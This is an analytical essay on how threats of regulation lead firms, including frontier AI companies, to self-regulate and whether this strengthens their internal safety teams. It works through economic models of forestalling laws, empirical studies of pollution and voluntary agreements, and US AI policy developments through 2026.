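# Regulatory threats, corporate self-regulation and the influence of safety staff inside companies

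## What regulatory threats, self-regulation and internal advocates are

Companies often adopt safety, privacy or environmental rules that no law requires, commonly because they fear a law will follow if they don't. *Ruling by bullying* (Álvarez Ugarte, 2026) lists studies of this behaviour in industries including broadcasting, energy, mining, breakfast cereal, hedge funds and Swedish textiles. It matters now in AI because the companies that build the most capable models wrote many of the safeguards on them while governments were discussing whether to do it for them.

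People who want more caution from such companies sometimes hope that the threat of regulation will do good even if no law follows. In its full form, the claim is that a threat makes a firm more careful, partly because it strengthens the employees who were already arguing for care, and that the gain survives. Four premises have to hold:

1. The threat raises the expected cost of doing nothing.
2. The firm can lower that cost by acting on its own.
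3. The need to act gives more say to the people inside the firm who press for caution.
4. The resulting effort lasts.

The expected cost of a law is its cost if passed multiplied by the chance that it passes. If a firm thinks a law would cost it $100 million and has a 40% chance of passing, the expected cost of doing nothing is $40 million. If a $10 million programme of voluntary testing would cut that chance to 20%, the firm's total expected cost falls to $30 million, so the programme is worth running. If legislators would pass the same law regardless, the $10 million is wasted. Börzel (2010), in *Governance with/out Government*, describes the same calculation for industry-wide agreements. These are expensive to negotiate and firms have no duty to serve the public interest, so firms may need the prospect of an imposed decision before they find a voluntary agreement worthwhile.

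A company that wants to head off a law needs someone who understands the hazard, can design a test for it and can explain the test to officials. Safety staff are natural candidates, and the work may bring them a larger budget and a place in meetings they did not previously attend. But the company could instead have its lawyers and lobbyists draft a reassuring public document without involving safety staff.

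Börzel argues that firms are less inclined to go back on a voluntary commitment when the state might intervene. If that is right, they should become more inclined to do so as intervention becomes less likely, unless something else sustains the effort, such as a contract, a settled routine or staff who would resign if the company dropped it.

The premises are independent, so evidence for one lends little support to the others. A threat may produce pledges without strengthening anyone inside the company. It may also strengthen a safety team for a year while hearings are under way, then leave the team exposed to cuts once the bill fails. Firms may have little reason to restrain themselves if a law is very likely and they cannot prevent it. Each premise could hold most of the time and the argument would still fail fairly often.

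### What counts as a regulatory threat

A regulatory threat is the prospect, stated or implied, that a public authority will impose binding rules or sanctions unless firms change their conduct. Halfteck (2006), in *Legislative Threats*, points out that such a threat also contains a promise that legislators will forgo the law if and only if the firms comply. The threat therefore gives a firm a reason to act early only if the firm expects compliance to prevent a law that would otherwise pass.

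Álvarez Ugarte prefers a much broader definition. He defines a threat as any public or private statement or act in which an official with regulatory power over someone expresses or implies a wish that they behave differently. The official need not mention a consequence. In one of his examples, Richard Wiley, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (the US broadcasting regulator), pressed television networks in the 1970s to adopt a "Family Hour" suitable for children. Wiley later testified that he had only been sharing some thoughts, but the broadcasters complied quickly.

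This broad definition fits how officials behave, but it covers almost every conversation between a regulator and a firm. A researcher who used it would struggle to find comparison firms that were under no threat. The narrower definition, which requires a prospect of binding rules or sanctions, is more useful for studying cause and effect.

Álvarez Ugarte also sorts threats along two scales, from private to public and from informal to formal. A hearing, a white paper or a formal request for information suggests a stronger commitment to regulating than a remark over the telephone. Outsiders can also observe such steps far more easily, so researchers probably know more about public and formal threats than about private and informal ones. Álvarez Ugarte treats threats to enforce an existing law as similar but separate. The distinction is less clear when the law is vague, because a firm may find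 it hard to tell a new rule from a new interpretation of an old one.

Political scientists call the background possibility of state intervention the "shadow of hierarchy". Hierarchy here means the state's power to impose a decision on those who object. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf first used the phrase in a 1993 paper and developed it in a 1997 book. *ガバナンス・ネットワークと｢ヒエラルキーの影｣* (Kazama 風間, 2021) traces the idea to 1970s research on German federal ministries by Scharpf and Renate Mayntz, in which departments agreed more readily because either side could appeal to a common superior. Researchers disagree about whether self-regulation needs such a shadow. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) describes a European effort to standardise freight containers that broke down after the threat of intervention arrived.

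### Self-regulation, pledges and their neighbours

Self-regulation consists of rules that a firm or an industry sets for itself and applies without being legally required to. It can be confused with co-regulation and with legal compliance. For example, a company regulates itself if it decides on its own that every new AI model must pass a test for hacking ability before release. If the company and a ministry write that rule together, it is co-regulation, which Héritier and Lehmkuhl's *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* defines as joint rule-making by public and private actors. If a statute already requires the test, a company that runs it is complying with the law.

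Héritier and Lehmkuhl add an intermediate form, "regulated self-regulation", in which private actors make the rules within a framework set by legislation. Real cases do not always fit one type. Twenty leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, suggests that the text probably came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies. No law required them to sign, so the commitments look like self-regulation, but if CSIS is right about the drafting, governments helped word them. The classification can also change while the conduct stays the same. Large developers that published their safety policies by choice in 2024 have been required to do so in California since the state's S.B. 53 came into force.

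It is also odd to call rules voluntary when a firm adopts them under threat. Héritier and Lehmkuhl define self-regulation as policymaking independent of politicians' intervention, yet they treat the threat of legislation as one of its main causes. These positions are consistent if independence refers only to who writes the rules, whatever their reason for writing them. Börzel lists "private self-regulation in the shadow of hierarchy" separately from private self-regulation with no public involvement, which she regards as rare.

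A pledge, or voluntary commitment, is a public promise about how a company will behave, which no law requires it to make. Pledges and self-regulation only partly overlap, since a company may run a strict internal review that it never announces, or announce a commitment that changes none of its procedures. Pledges are much easier for outsiders to count than self-regulation, so a tally of signatures can overstate how much self-regulation a threat has produced.

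A boycott, a hostile press campaign or a staff walkout can push a firm to adopt voluntary rules, just as governments can. Customers can take their money elsewhere and employees can resign, but only the state can fine the company or forbid it to sell its product. Campaign groups cannot impose rules either, but they can ask legislators to do so. In a letter of 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied organisations asked US Senate leaders for mandatory, enforceable safety standards for advanced AI. The letter adds to the regulatory threat only to the extent that companies think senators might act on it.

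These pressures tend to arrive together. An accident that angers customers also leads to hearings, and afterwards it is hard to say which of the two moved the company. Kazama reports a sceptical argument by the political scientist Annette Töller, who studied voluntary regulation in the pharmaceutical industry. Töller argues that governments turn to voluntary schemes because they lack the capacity to regulate, and so cannot make credible threats. On this view, firms regulate themselves because of social pressure from consumers and campaigners, who can hurt their reputations. The argument seems too strong as a general rule, since a legislature may be able to pass a law and still prefer to save itself the trouble. But it does mean that when a voluntary rule is adopted during a legislative debate, the timing alone is weak evidence that the debate caused it.

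### Internal advocates and their standing

Börzel treats each firm or association as a single actor. To discuss the claim that regulatory threats strengthen cautious employees, we also need terms for what happens inside these organizations.

An internal advocate is an employee or team that presses the firm, as part of the job or out of conviction, for more safety, privacy or care than it would otherwise choose. Examples include chief privacy officers and trust-and-safety teams, which write and enforce the rules on what users of a social media company may post. At AI companies the role falls mainly to safety teams, which test models for dangerous behaviour and work on ways to prevent it. Job titles are an imperfect guide to who is an advocate, because an engineer with no safety duties may object to a launch, and a compliance department may see its task as getting products out with the least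 legal trouble.

An internal team's standing is its actual budget, access to decision-makers, say over releases and freedom to object without penalty. A team can gain in one of these while losing in another. Two safety teams of fifty people would look equal by headcount even if one had to approve every launch and the other learned of launches from public announcements. Budgets and headcounts sometimes become public, but a team's power to delay a product shows mostly in disputes that outsiders never hear about. Changes in standing are therefore hard to measure, and even harder to attribute to a regulatory threat.

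Law can directly provide part of the standing that internal advocates need. CSIS compared nine texts on the governance of advanced AI, including six American state bills, and found whistleblower protections in all except New York's RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments. Such protections make it less dangerous for an employee to object, but they do not oblige a chief executive to listen.

Employees can also put pressure on a firm themselves, for example when researchers threaten to leave for a competitor. A safety team can win a dispute this way because its members are hard to replace, whether or not the state is threatening to regulate. In the mechanism described by the four premises, the pressure comes from the state, and employees gain influence because the firm needs a response to it.

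### Frontier AI companies and the pressure on them

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. The usual American examples are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. US bills often identify such developers by the amount of computation used to train a model, together with a threshold for computing costs or revenue.

Most of these companies have a safety framework, a published policy in which the company names dangerous capabilities in advance and commits to testing its models for them and adding particular safeguards if the tests find them. A framework might require that a model able to give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon have stronger defences against theft and misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. Because the company writes the framework itself, it can also change it, as Anthropic has done.

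Legislators have since adopted the idea of safety frameworks. CSIS found that all nine texts require companies to write a safety framework, publish it at least in redacted form, assess the risks of each model and reduce them. The state bills target extreme harm, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did, which makes it harder to tell whether the threat of law has been shaping company practice or company practice has been shaping the law.

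Regulatory pressure on AI companies in the United States rose in 2023 and 2024, fell in 2025 and rose again from the middle of 2026. CSIS records most of the earlier events. In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for licensing powerful models, and President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the risks of AI. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have placed safety duties on developers. In July 2025 President Donald Trump's administration published an AI Action Plan that called for an end to "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. California and New York still enacted laws on frontier models that year. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities autonomously, and the White House briefly considered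 government review of such models before release. The order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By then, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), the day Trump announced a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary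 "accord" on AI standards*).

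## Why a firm would restrain itself to forestall a law

Forestalling a law means acting voluntarily so that the law becomes less likely or weaker. Economists mostly call this preemption, though in American law that word means national law overriding state laws. Companies have been fairly open about doing it. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting future regulations*, quote Herbert Phillips, technical director of the Association of Home Appliance Manufacturers, who thought that "the only way to avoid government regulation is to move faster than the government". They also cite six large Wall Street securities firms that agreed in 1995 to tighten their controls on derivatives sales to head off legal restrictions.

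### When voluntary effort pays

The firm's comparison of expected costs can be written as a general condition. Let L be its loss under the law, c the cost of the voluntary effort, and p0 and p1 the law's probability without and with that effort. The effort is worthwhile if c + p1 × L is less than p0 × L, which rearranges to:

c < (p0 − p1) × L

Suppose a law would cost a firm $100 million, and the firm could make the law less likely by spending $15 million on self-regulation. If that cuts the law's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, the expected saving is 0.3 × $100 million = $30 million, so the firm acts. If it cuts the probability from 0.1 to 0.025, the expected saving is only $7.5 million, and the firm does nothing. The probability falls by three quarters in both cases, but the saving depends on the absolute drop. A remote threat therefore produces little restraint, even from a firm that could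 almost eliminate it. A nearly certain law also produces little if the firm can only lower the probability from, say, 0.95 to 0.9.

Effort can also save the firm money by making the law milder. If the probability of a law stays at 0.4 but the law would cost the firm 50 instead of 100, the firm's expected cost falls by 20. Harm to the public enters the calculation only through its effect on what legislators do.

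Now suppose four firms face the same law. Each would lose 100 if it passed, and each can make the effort for 15. Each firm's effort lowers the probability by 0.075, so if all four act, it falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Each firm's expected cost then falls from 40 to 25, with 15 for the effort and 10 for the remaining risk. But a single firm that acts reduces its own expected loss by only 7.5, half of what it spends. Even if the other three have acted, the fourth does better by holding back, because it then faces a probability of 0.175 and an expected cost of 17.5, compared with 25 if it joins. So no firm acts, although all four would be better off if they all did. This free riding arises because three quarters of the benefit of each firm's spending goes to its competitors.

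The problem eases if legislators would drop the bill only when all four firms took part. A firm that withdrew would then raise the probability of the law back to 0.4, losing 30 to save 15. No firm would want to go first, but a trade association could collect promises from all four that take effect together.

### What keeps citizens from campaigning

The probability of a law depends partly on whether anyone campaigns for it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this with polluting firms and consumers who buy their product but dislike the pollution. First, the firms choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to enter politics. Entering takes effort even before they lobby, because they have to learn what the pollution does to them, work out which remedy to demand and agree on a strategy. If they enter, both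 they and the firms lobby, and the government may require cuts beyond the voluntary ones. Finally, the firms decide how much to produce and compete in the market.

The firms can work out in advance how large a voluntary cut in pollution would persuade consumers not to campaign, and it is smaller than the cut consumers would win by campaigning. Suppose a campaign would win consumers cleaner air worth 10 to them, at a cost of 4 in organising and lobbying. They would gain 6 overall, so the voluntary cut has to be worth at least 6 to them. In the model it has to be worth a bit more, because cuts the firms have already made also raise the total that consumers would end up with after a campaign.

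The size of the firms' voluntary cuts depends on how much it costs consumers to organise. When the cost is very high, consumers stay out whatever the firms do, so the firms cut nothing. As the cost falls, the firms start to make voluntary cuts, and need larger ones to keep consumers out. But if the cost falls far enough, the firms may find it cheaper to fight and make no voluntary cuts. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that public funding for citizens' lobbying could leave both consumers and firms worse off.

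Firms that cannot coordinate forestall laws in fewer cases. They still make some voluntary cuts when the cut needed to forestall a law is small, because each firm can see that its own withdrawal would bring on the campaign. Maxwell and colleagues cite work by Arora and Cason that found voluntary pollution cuts more likely in industries that a few large firms do not dominate, although free riding might be expected to get worse as the number of firms rises. Maxwell and colleagues explain that the number of firms also affects how strict a law the political fight would produce, and so how much the firms must do to prevent the fight.

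When firms forestall a law in this model, both they and consumers do better than they would in a political fight. The firms could have chosen to fight, so they must prefer to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers gain even though the firms act to stop them from campaigning. A voluntary cut of one unit lowers the compulsory cut that a campaign would win, but by less than one unit, so consumers who campaigned anyway would get cleaner air than if the firms had done nothing. If they still prefer not to campaign, they must be better off than they would have been in a fight without the voluntary cut.

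This result depends on some strong assumptions, including that lobbying by one side has only a small effect on how much an extra dollar of lobbying achieves for the other. The comparison is with a costly political fight that, in the model, already produces weaker rules than would be best for society. Maxwell and colleagues accept that self-regulation may leave pollution even further from the socially best level.

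Maxwell and colleagues assume that firms cannot reverse their pollution cuts, for example because they have built a cleaner process into a factory. Of their assumptions, this one matters most for whether voluntary rules last. If a firm could switch the equipment off after consumers ended their campaign, consumers would have ended it for nothing. A safety framework that an AI company can rewrite is much easier to reverse than a factory process.

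### The toxic emissions test

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether a greater threat of regulation leads to larger voluntary cuts in pollution, using American data from 1987 to 1992. A federal law had just begun requiring manufacturers to report releases of more than 400 toxic chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the reports public. The test covered 17 of these chemicals, which they describe as unregulated at the time. For each state and year, they divided total releases by the value of goods shipped from the seven industries that accounted for most of the pollution.

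Nobody can observe the threat of regulation directly, so one study used a proxy: the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two conservation groups. Members value a clean environment and are already organised, so campaigning for regulation should be easier in states with many of them.

Pollution could change membership, by prompting people to join or by driving environmentalists to cleaner states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore used two-stage least squares. They first predicted each state's membership from characteristics such as education, income and the Republican vote in 1988, and then found that states with higher predicted membership had lower releases. The relationship was highly statistically significant. They reported the same conclusion when they published the study in 2000.

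Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% over the period, but membership does not explain all of this decline. The estimates also show a strong, separate downward trend, which may reflect better technology or the new publicity about emissions.

The method also requires that education and voting affect emissions only through conservation membership, once the analysis controls for income, population and a few other differences between states. That seems doubtful, because states with many graduates and few Republican voters might also enforce other environmental laws more strictly or have newer factories. Sierra Club members can also embarrass a local plant without help from a legislature, so the results might look much the same if firms were responding to their neighbours rather than to the threat of a law.

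Maxwell and colleagues discuss two other findings that are similarly ambiguous. In 1991 the EPA launched a voluntary programme to cut releases of the same 17 chemicals. Those releases fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, while releases of the other reported chemicals fell by 22%. Firms may have seen the programme as a sign that federal rules were coming, but it also offered them good publicity and some technical help. Konar and Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most when the emissions data were published went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Their managers could have been worried about legislators, investors or both. Overall, this is moderate evidence that outside pressure reduced pollution and weaker evidence that the prospect of a law was the reason.

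### Bargaining under a threat

Regulators often negotiate with firms, which the model of Maxwell and colleagues leaves out. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter who try to reach a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. With a single firm, both sides always prefer some agreement to leaving the outcome to the legislature. The firm gets more flexibility in how it cuts pollution, and the regulator saves administrative costs.

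The terms a firm should accept depend on the strength of the threat. If a law would cost a firm 100 and has a 0.4 probability of passing, the firm should accept any agreement that costs it less than 40. At a probability of 0.1, that limit falls to 10. Segerson and Miceli find that a strong enough threat can produce the ideal level of pollution control but may not, and that free riding makes agreement less likely when there are several firms.

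Segerson and Miceli treat the probability of legislation as fixed. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the regulator raise it with effort, for example by collecting evidence to put before legislators. They also let the firm cut some pollution on its own before talks begin. Once it has done so, the regulator has less to gain from a law and puts less effort into getting one.

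Suppose a law that would cost a firm 100 has a 50% chance of passing. The firm would accept an agreement that cost it up to 50. Now suppose the firm first takes steps costing 20, and the regulator eases off so that the chance of a law falls to 20%. Without an agreement, the firm's expected cost is 36, because it has a 20% chance of paying 100 and an 80% chance of paying only the 20 it has already spent. It will refuse any agreement that costs more than 36 in total, so the regulator may well end up with less than if the firm had done nothing before the talks.

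Fleckinger and Glachant find that self-regulation reduces social welfare when a negotiated agreement follows it. The firm regulates itself in advance only if the regulator is a tough negotiator, because it would keep most of the gains from negotiating with a weak one anyway. If the regulator can only legislate, self-regulation improves welfare, because the regulator could still push just as hard for the law, and the public would still have the firm's own measures if the bill failed.

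These conclusions depend on each model's assumptions. When the regulator can influence how strict a law is but not whether it passes, self-regulation makes no difference to welfare. Lyon and Maxwell found self-regulation beneficial in a 2003 model where threats are uncertain and an agreement comes only after a bill has failed. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* includes both a benefit and a harm, since self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. Whether a voluntary measure is good or bad for the public therefore depends on what officials would have done next. Even a sincere pledge that the firm keeps can be a loss if it replaced a stricter agreement.

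### Whether modest programmes reduce demand for law

All of this assumes that people want a law less once firms have acted. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this assumption in experiments with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. The conservation organisation Audubon helped them study the activists. Relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation.

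This suggests that c in the forestalling condition can be small. If an inexpensive programme satisfies the people who would otherwise demand a law, a firm can avoid a large loss without doing much about the underlying problem. The result for activists is perhaps the most surprising, since one might expect them to be the hardest to satisfy. Maxwell and colleagues mention a real example, in which Union Carbide reportedly cited the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

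Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company in an industry joined. Suppose that, of the four firms, the first three to join each lower the probability of a law by only 0.03 and the fourth lowers it by 0.21, so the total drop is still 0.3. Once all four have joined, any firm that left would save 15 but add 21 to its expected loss, so none would leave. Universal programmes may therefore be more stable than the simple free-riding example implies, although companies still have to get everyone to join.

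The experiments measured how people responded to programmes, but a legislature's decision also depends on party leaders, lobbyists and the time available. A campaign group could tell people that a programme is inadequate, which might undo part of the effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) sets out the competing hypothesis that a company's voluntary action alerts people to a problem and so increases support for a law. In that case p1 would be higher than p0, and a firm that wanted only to avoid regulation should keep quiet.

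### AI safety techniques and the question of motive

AI companies' voluntary efforts are often technical, such as testing models or training them to refuse dangerous requests. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that techniques companies present as protective can also reduce the companies' regulatory burden. They borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding existing law and changing future law.

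A company can avoid a law by designing its product so that the law arguably does not apply. In 2018 Google and Mastercard made a deal to use encrypted data to link online ads to purchases in shops. Google argued that the encryption stopped each company from seeing the other's personally identifiable information, which is what privacy laws mostly cover. In 2021 Google told the European Union that privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to meet some of the draft AI Act's requirements on datasets. Such designs do not change the probability of a law, but they reduce L, what the company loses under it.

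Changing future law is closer to forestalling it. Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, the tests that measure whether a model has a dangerous capability. Companies describe these tests as rigorous enough to support their own safety frameworks, but have also argued against strict rules on the grounds that the field is immature. In its 2024 letter on S.B. 1047, the California bill that Newsom later vetoed, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had made a related argument in 2023, urging governments to help the science of testing mature. Yew and Judge think such arguments direct officials towards voluntary standards and further research. They make a similar point about openly released models, which Google asked to have exempted from the AI Act. The final law exempts them in many cases.

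The companies' two claims about testing can both be true, because a test might be good enough to justify extra precautions inside a company but too unreliable to justify a fine. In that case, the argument against legislation should weaken as the tests improve, and a company that continued to oppose legislation would need a better reason for doing so.

Yew and Judge show that companies use the techniques in arguments about regulation, but not that companies developed them for that purpose. Nor do they argue that the techniques fail to protect people. Some people expect pledges to prepare the way for law, and if they are right, a published safety test would make regulation easier.

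A company's motive is a poor reason to dismiss a safeguard that works. A filter that reliably prevents a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects people just as well when the company installed it purely to avoid a law.

Motive still helps predict what the company will do next. Suppose the filter costs 15, a reassuring report costs 5, and legislators cannot tell which of them reduces the risk. The law would cost the company 100, and either measure lowers its probability by 0.2, for an expected saving of 20. The company therefore gains 5 from the filter and 15 from the report, so if it cares only about the law, it publishes the report. If it has already installed the filter and an election then makes the law very unlikely, it has no reason to keep paying for it. A company that also cared about the harm might choose the filter and keep it.

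Even a filter that works can leave the public worse off. If a bill would have required the same filter at five companies, but legislators dropped it because one company had already installed one, the public has one filter instead of five. If the bill would have failed anyway, that one filter is a gain.

Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motive, but governments can change which measures benefit the company. If officials could test safeguards themselves, a report unsupported by real safeguards would no longer reduce the chance of a law. Even a company that cared only about avoiding regulation would then have a reason to install the filter.

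## What makes a regulatory threat credible to technology firms

Firms respond to a threat only if they expect the authority making it to act when they do nothing, and to drop or soften its plans when they change their conduct. Álvarez Ugarte quotes Senator Dianne Feinstein, who told internet companies both things at a 2017 hearing on disinformation: "you have to be the ones to do something about it, or we will".

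The second expectation is easy to overlook. If a regulator will require a hacking test for every new AI model from 1 January, whatever the companies do, a company that starts testing in the autumn will face the same rule as one that does nothing. The early tester may get some useful practice, but it has little reason to test for anything the rule will not cover.

TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had a similar experience with Congress. According to Álvarez Ugarte, it moved the default storage of American users' data to servers in the United States to calm fears about its links to the Chinese government. Congress still passed a law against the company in April 2024. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they would gain little from making concessions to Congress.

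### What a firm can check

To judge a threat, a firm can ask whether the authority wants to act, has the legal power to do so, has staff who understand the technology and has any leverage over the firm. It can also ask whether there is a deadline and whether compliance would end the matter.

Carrying out a threat takes time and can lose a politician allies, so firms look for signs that the politician will follow through. *Legislative Threats* considers how a prior commitment, a reputation to protect, or emotion can make a legislator do so. Anger, for example, may lead a senator to press on with a bill they would otherwise trade away.

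A regulator's threat can work even when its legal basis is weak. In 2004 Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech that set out four "Internet Freedoms" for providers to respect, although the FCC had made no such rule. *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014) describes two cases that followed. The FCC first investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and the company settled in less than a month for $15,000. When the FCC later enforced similar principles against Comcast, a far larger company, Comcast went to court and won in 2010 because the FCC had no jurisdiction over its internet service. A threat with a weak legal basis may therefore work only on firms that cannot afford to fight it.

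Regulators' technical competence affects both expectations. Officials who cannot tell a dangerous model from a safe one will find it hard to justify a sanction or to recognise that a firm has fixed the problem.

An authority can put pressure on a firm if it controls something the firm needs. Brito gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration, which sends companies warning letters and has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a company until it resolves the complaint. The federal government is the country's largest buyer of prescription drugs, so companies often have little choice but to comply. Álvarez Ugarte makes a similar point about internet platforms, which depend on laws that protect them from liability for what their users post, and legislators can threaten to remove that protection.

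Without a deadline, a firm can wait to see whether the threat becomes more serious before spending money on a response. The congressional calendar usually helps the firm, because bills lapse if they have not passed by the end of a two-year Congress.

Finally, whoever makes the threat has to be able to promise that compliance will end the matter. A regulator can close an investigation, but a member of Congress who withdraws a bill cannot bind 534 colleagues or members elected later. A legislature's threats therefore tend to be weaker on this point than an agency's, even when the legislature has much more legal power.

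### The paper and plastics agreements in Europe

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied why the European paper and plastics industries regulated themselves through voluntary environmental agreements and how well those agreements worked. The threat in both cases was environmental legislation.

Héritier and Eckert found that the threat of legislation made two industries willing to regulate themselves. Once the industries had avoided legislation, they carried out their agreements under only weak government control. They then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to different market incentives. For example, a manufacturer has a reason to keep recovering material without close oversight if it can sell that material, but not if it loses money on every tonne.

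Because both industries faced a threat, comparing them cannot show what either would have done without one. The comparison is more useful for explaining what happened after the agreements. The second finding is probably more important for AI, because it suggests that officials who use a threat to obtain a promise can be left with little means of enforcing it. To restore the pressure, they would have to revive a legislative project they had already set aside.

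### When a stronger threat produces less effort

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, question whether firms do more as a threat gets stronger, using a simpler version of the model by Maxwell and colleagues. The industry again chooses an irreversible cut in pollution before an environmental group decides whether to campaign. If the group campaigns, the regulator proposes a law, which passes with a fixed probability p.

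Suppose the law would require a cut of 50 units, each worth 1 to the group, and a campaign costs the group 5. A cut of z units costs the industry z²/100, so the law would cost it 25. After a voluntary cut of V, a successful campaign would gain the group only the remaining 50 − V units. The group therefore stays out if p × (50 − V) is no more than 5, and the smallest cut that keeps it out is:

V = 50 − 5/p

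The industry makes this cut if it costs less than the expected cost of doing nothing, which is 25p.

| Chance that the bill passes | Cut needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 16.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 | Cuts 16.7 |
| 50% | 40 | 16 | 12.5 | Nothing |
| 90% | 44.4 | 19.8 | 22.5 | Cuts 44.4 |

If a campaign has a 15% chance of producing a law, the group has little to gain from campaigning, so a small voluntary cut is enough to dissuade it. At 50%, the industry would have to make a large cut to prevent a campaign, and it has an even chance of escaping the law if it doesn't, so it takes the risk. At 90%, a campaign would almost certainly force the industry to cut by 50, so it prefers to cut by a little less and avoid the campaign. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that as an issue matures and a law becomes more likely,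 an early burst of voluntary action may be followed by a quiet period and then a second burst.

The industry in this example would act even if the bill were certain to pass once proposed, because it could still prevent the campaign that leads to the proposal. The case of the regulator with the 1 January rule is different because nothing the companies do can stop the rule.

Lyon and Maxwell also simulated cases in which the industry does not know how much a campaign would cost the group, assuming a 90% chance of the bill passing. When campaigns were expensive on average, greater uncertainty raised the voluntary cut from 32 to 37, on the scale used above, because the industry insured itself against a group that could campaign cheaply. When campaigns were cheap on average, greater uncertainty lowered the cut from 45 to 39, because deterring every possible group became too expensive and the industry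 settled for deterring only those with high costs.

This may help explain why firms sometimes act when a law looks remote. Lyon and Maxwell mention 28 large companies that promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 4% by 2006, while the George W. Bush administration rejected mandatory limits. The companies may have had other reasons, such as publicity, and one example does not test the model.

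The model is compatible with Héritier and Eckert's first finding, since the industry does nothing if there is no threat. It has no bearing on their second, because it assumes that the industry cannot reverse its cut. The main policy lesson is that making a bill somewhat more likely to pass will not reliably produce more voluntary effort, since in the example, raising the probability from 15% to 50% ends that effort.

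### Threats as a substitute for rules

Some officials use threats because they do not yet know what rule to write. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this when an industry is changing fast and the facts are unclear, such as just after a new technology is invented. A formal rule could lock in a bad guess for years, while doing nothing would let the industry set its norms without any public say. Wu finds informal threats much harder to justify in mature industries. AI in 2026 closely fits his description of an industry where they are justified.

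Brito replies that agencies can instead open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin to write a rule and stop if it proves unnecessary. He also argues that an agency without the knowledge to write a good rule also lacks the knowledge to make a good threat. This argument is persuasive when an official demands a particular design or business practice, but less so when the official asks a company to show what precautions it takes, because the company's answer gives the agency some of the knowledge it lacks.

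Wu thinks agencies can usually retract a mistaken threat. Brito doubts this because regulators may want to protect their reputations. If he is right, the reputation that makes firms take an official seriously also makes it harder for the official to back down when a firm has complied or the threat was misguided.

A more serious objection is that threats escape judicial review. A court can strike down a statute, but it may have nothing to examine if a company gives in to a telephone call. Brito notes that when companies sued over the Food and Drug Administration's warning letters, the agency argued that the disputes were not ready for a court to decide. *Legislative Threats* adds that a legislator can use a threat to obtain a policy that lacks majority support, and that the president has no chance to veto it. Álvarez Ugarte observes that American courts forbid officials to coerce companies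 but seldom hear such cases. A case arises only if the company resists or an outsider discovers what happened, and most of the communication is private.

In *Legislative Threats*, Halfteck accepts that threats can work better than statutes, partly because firms know more than lawmakers about their own business. He still concludes that their long-run damage to constitutional government outweighs the benefits in every case. He prefers legislation that takes effect after a delay and can expire under set conditions. Such a law could keep much of a threat's flexibility and would be more credible because the legislature would already have voted for it.

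### Bills in Congress

In 2026 Congress had the legal power to regulate AI companies and several proposals for doing so. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, counted three in mid-September: Kennedy's own bill, a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senators said none of them was advancing, and Sanders's ban has not become law. The president also opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), so a bill might have needed enough votes to override a veto.

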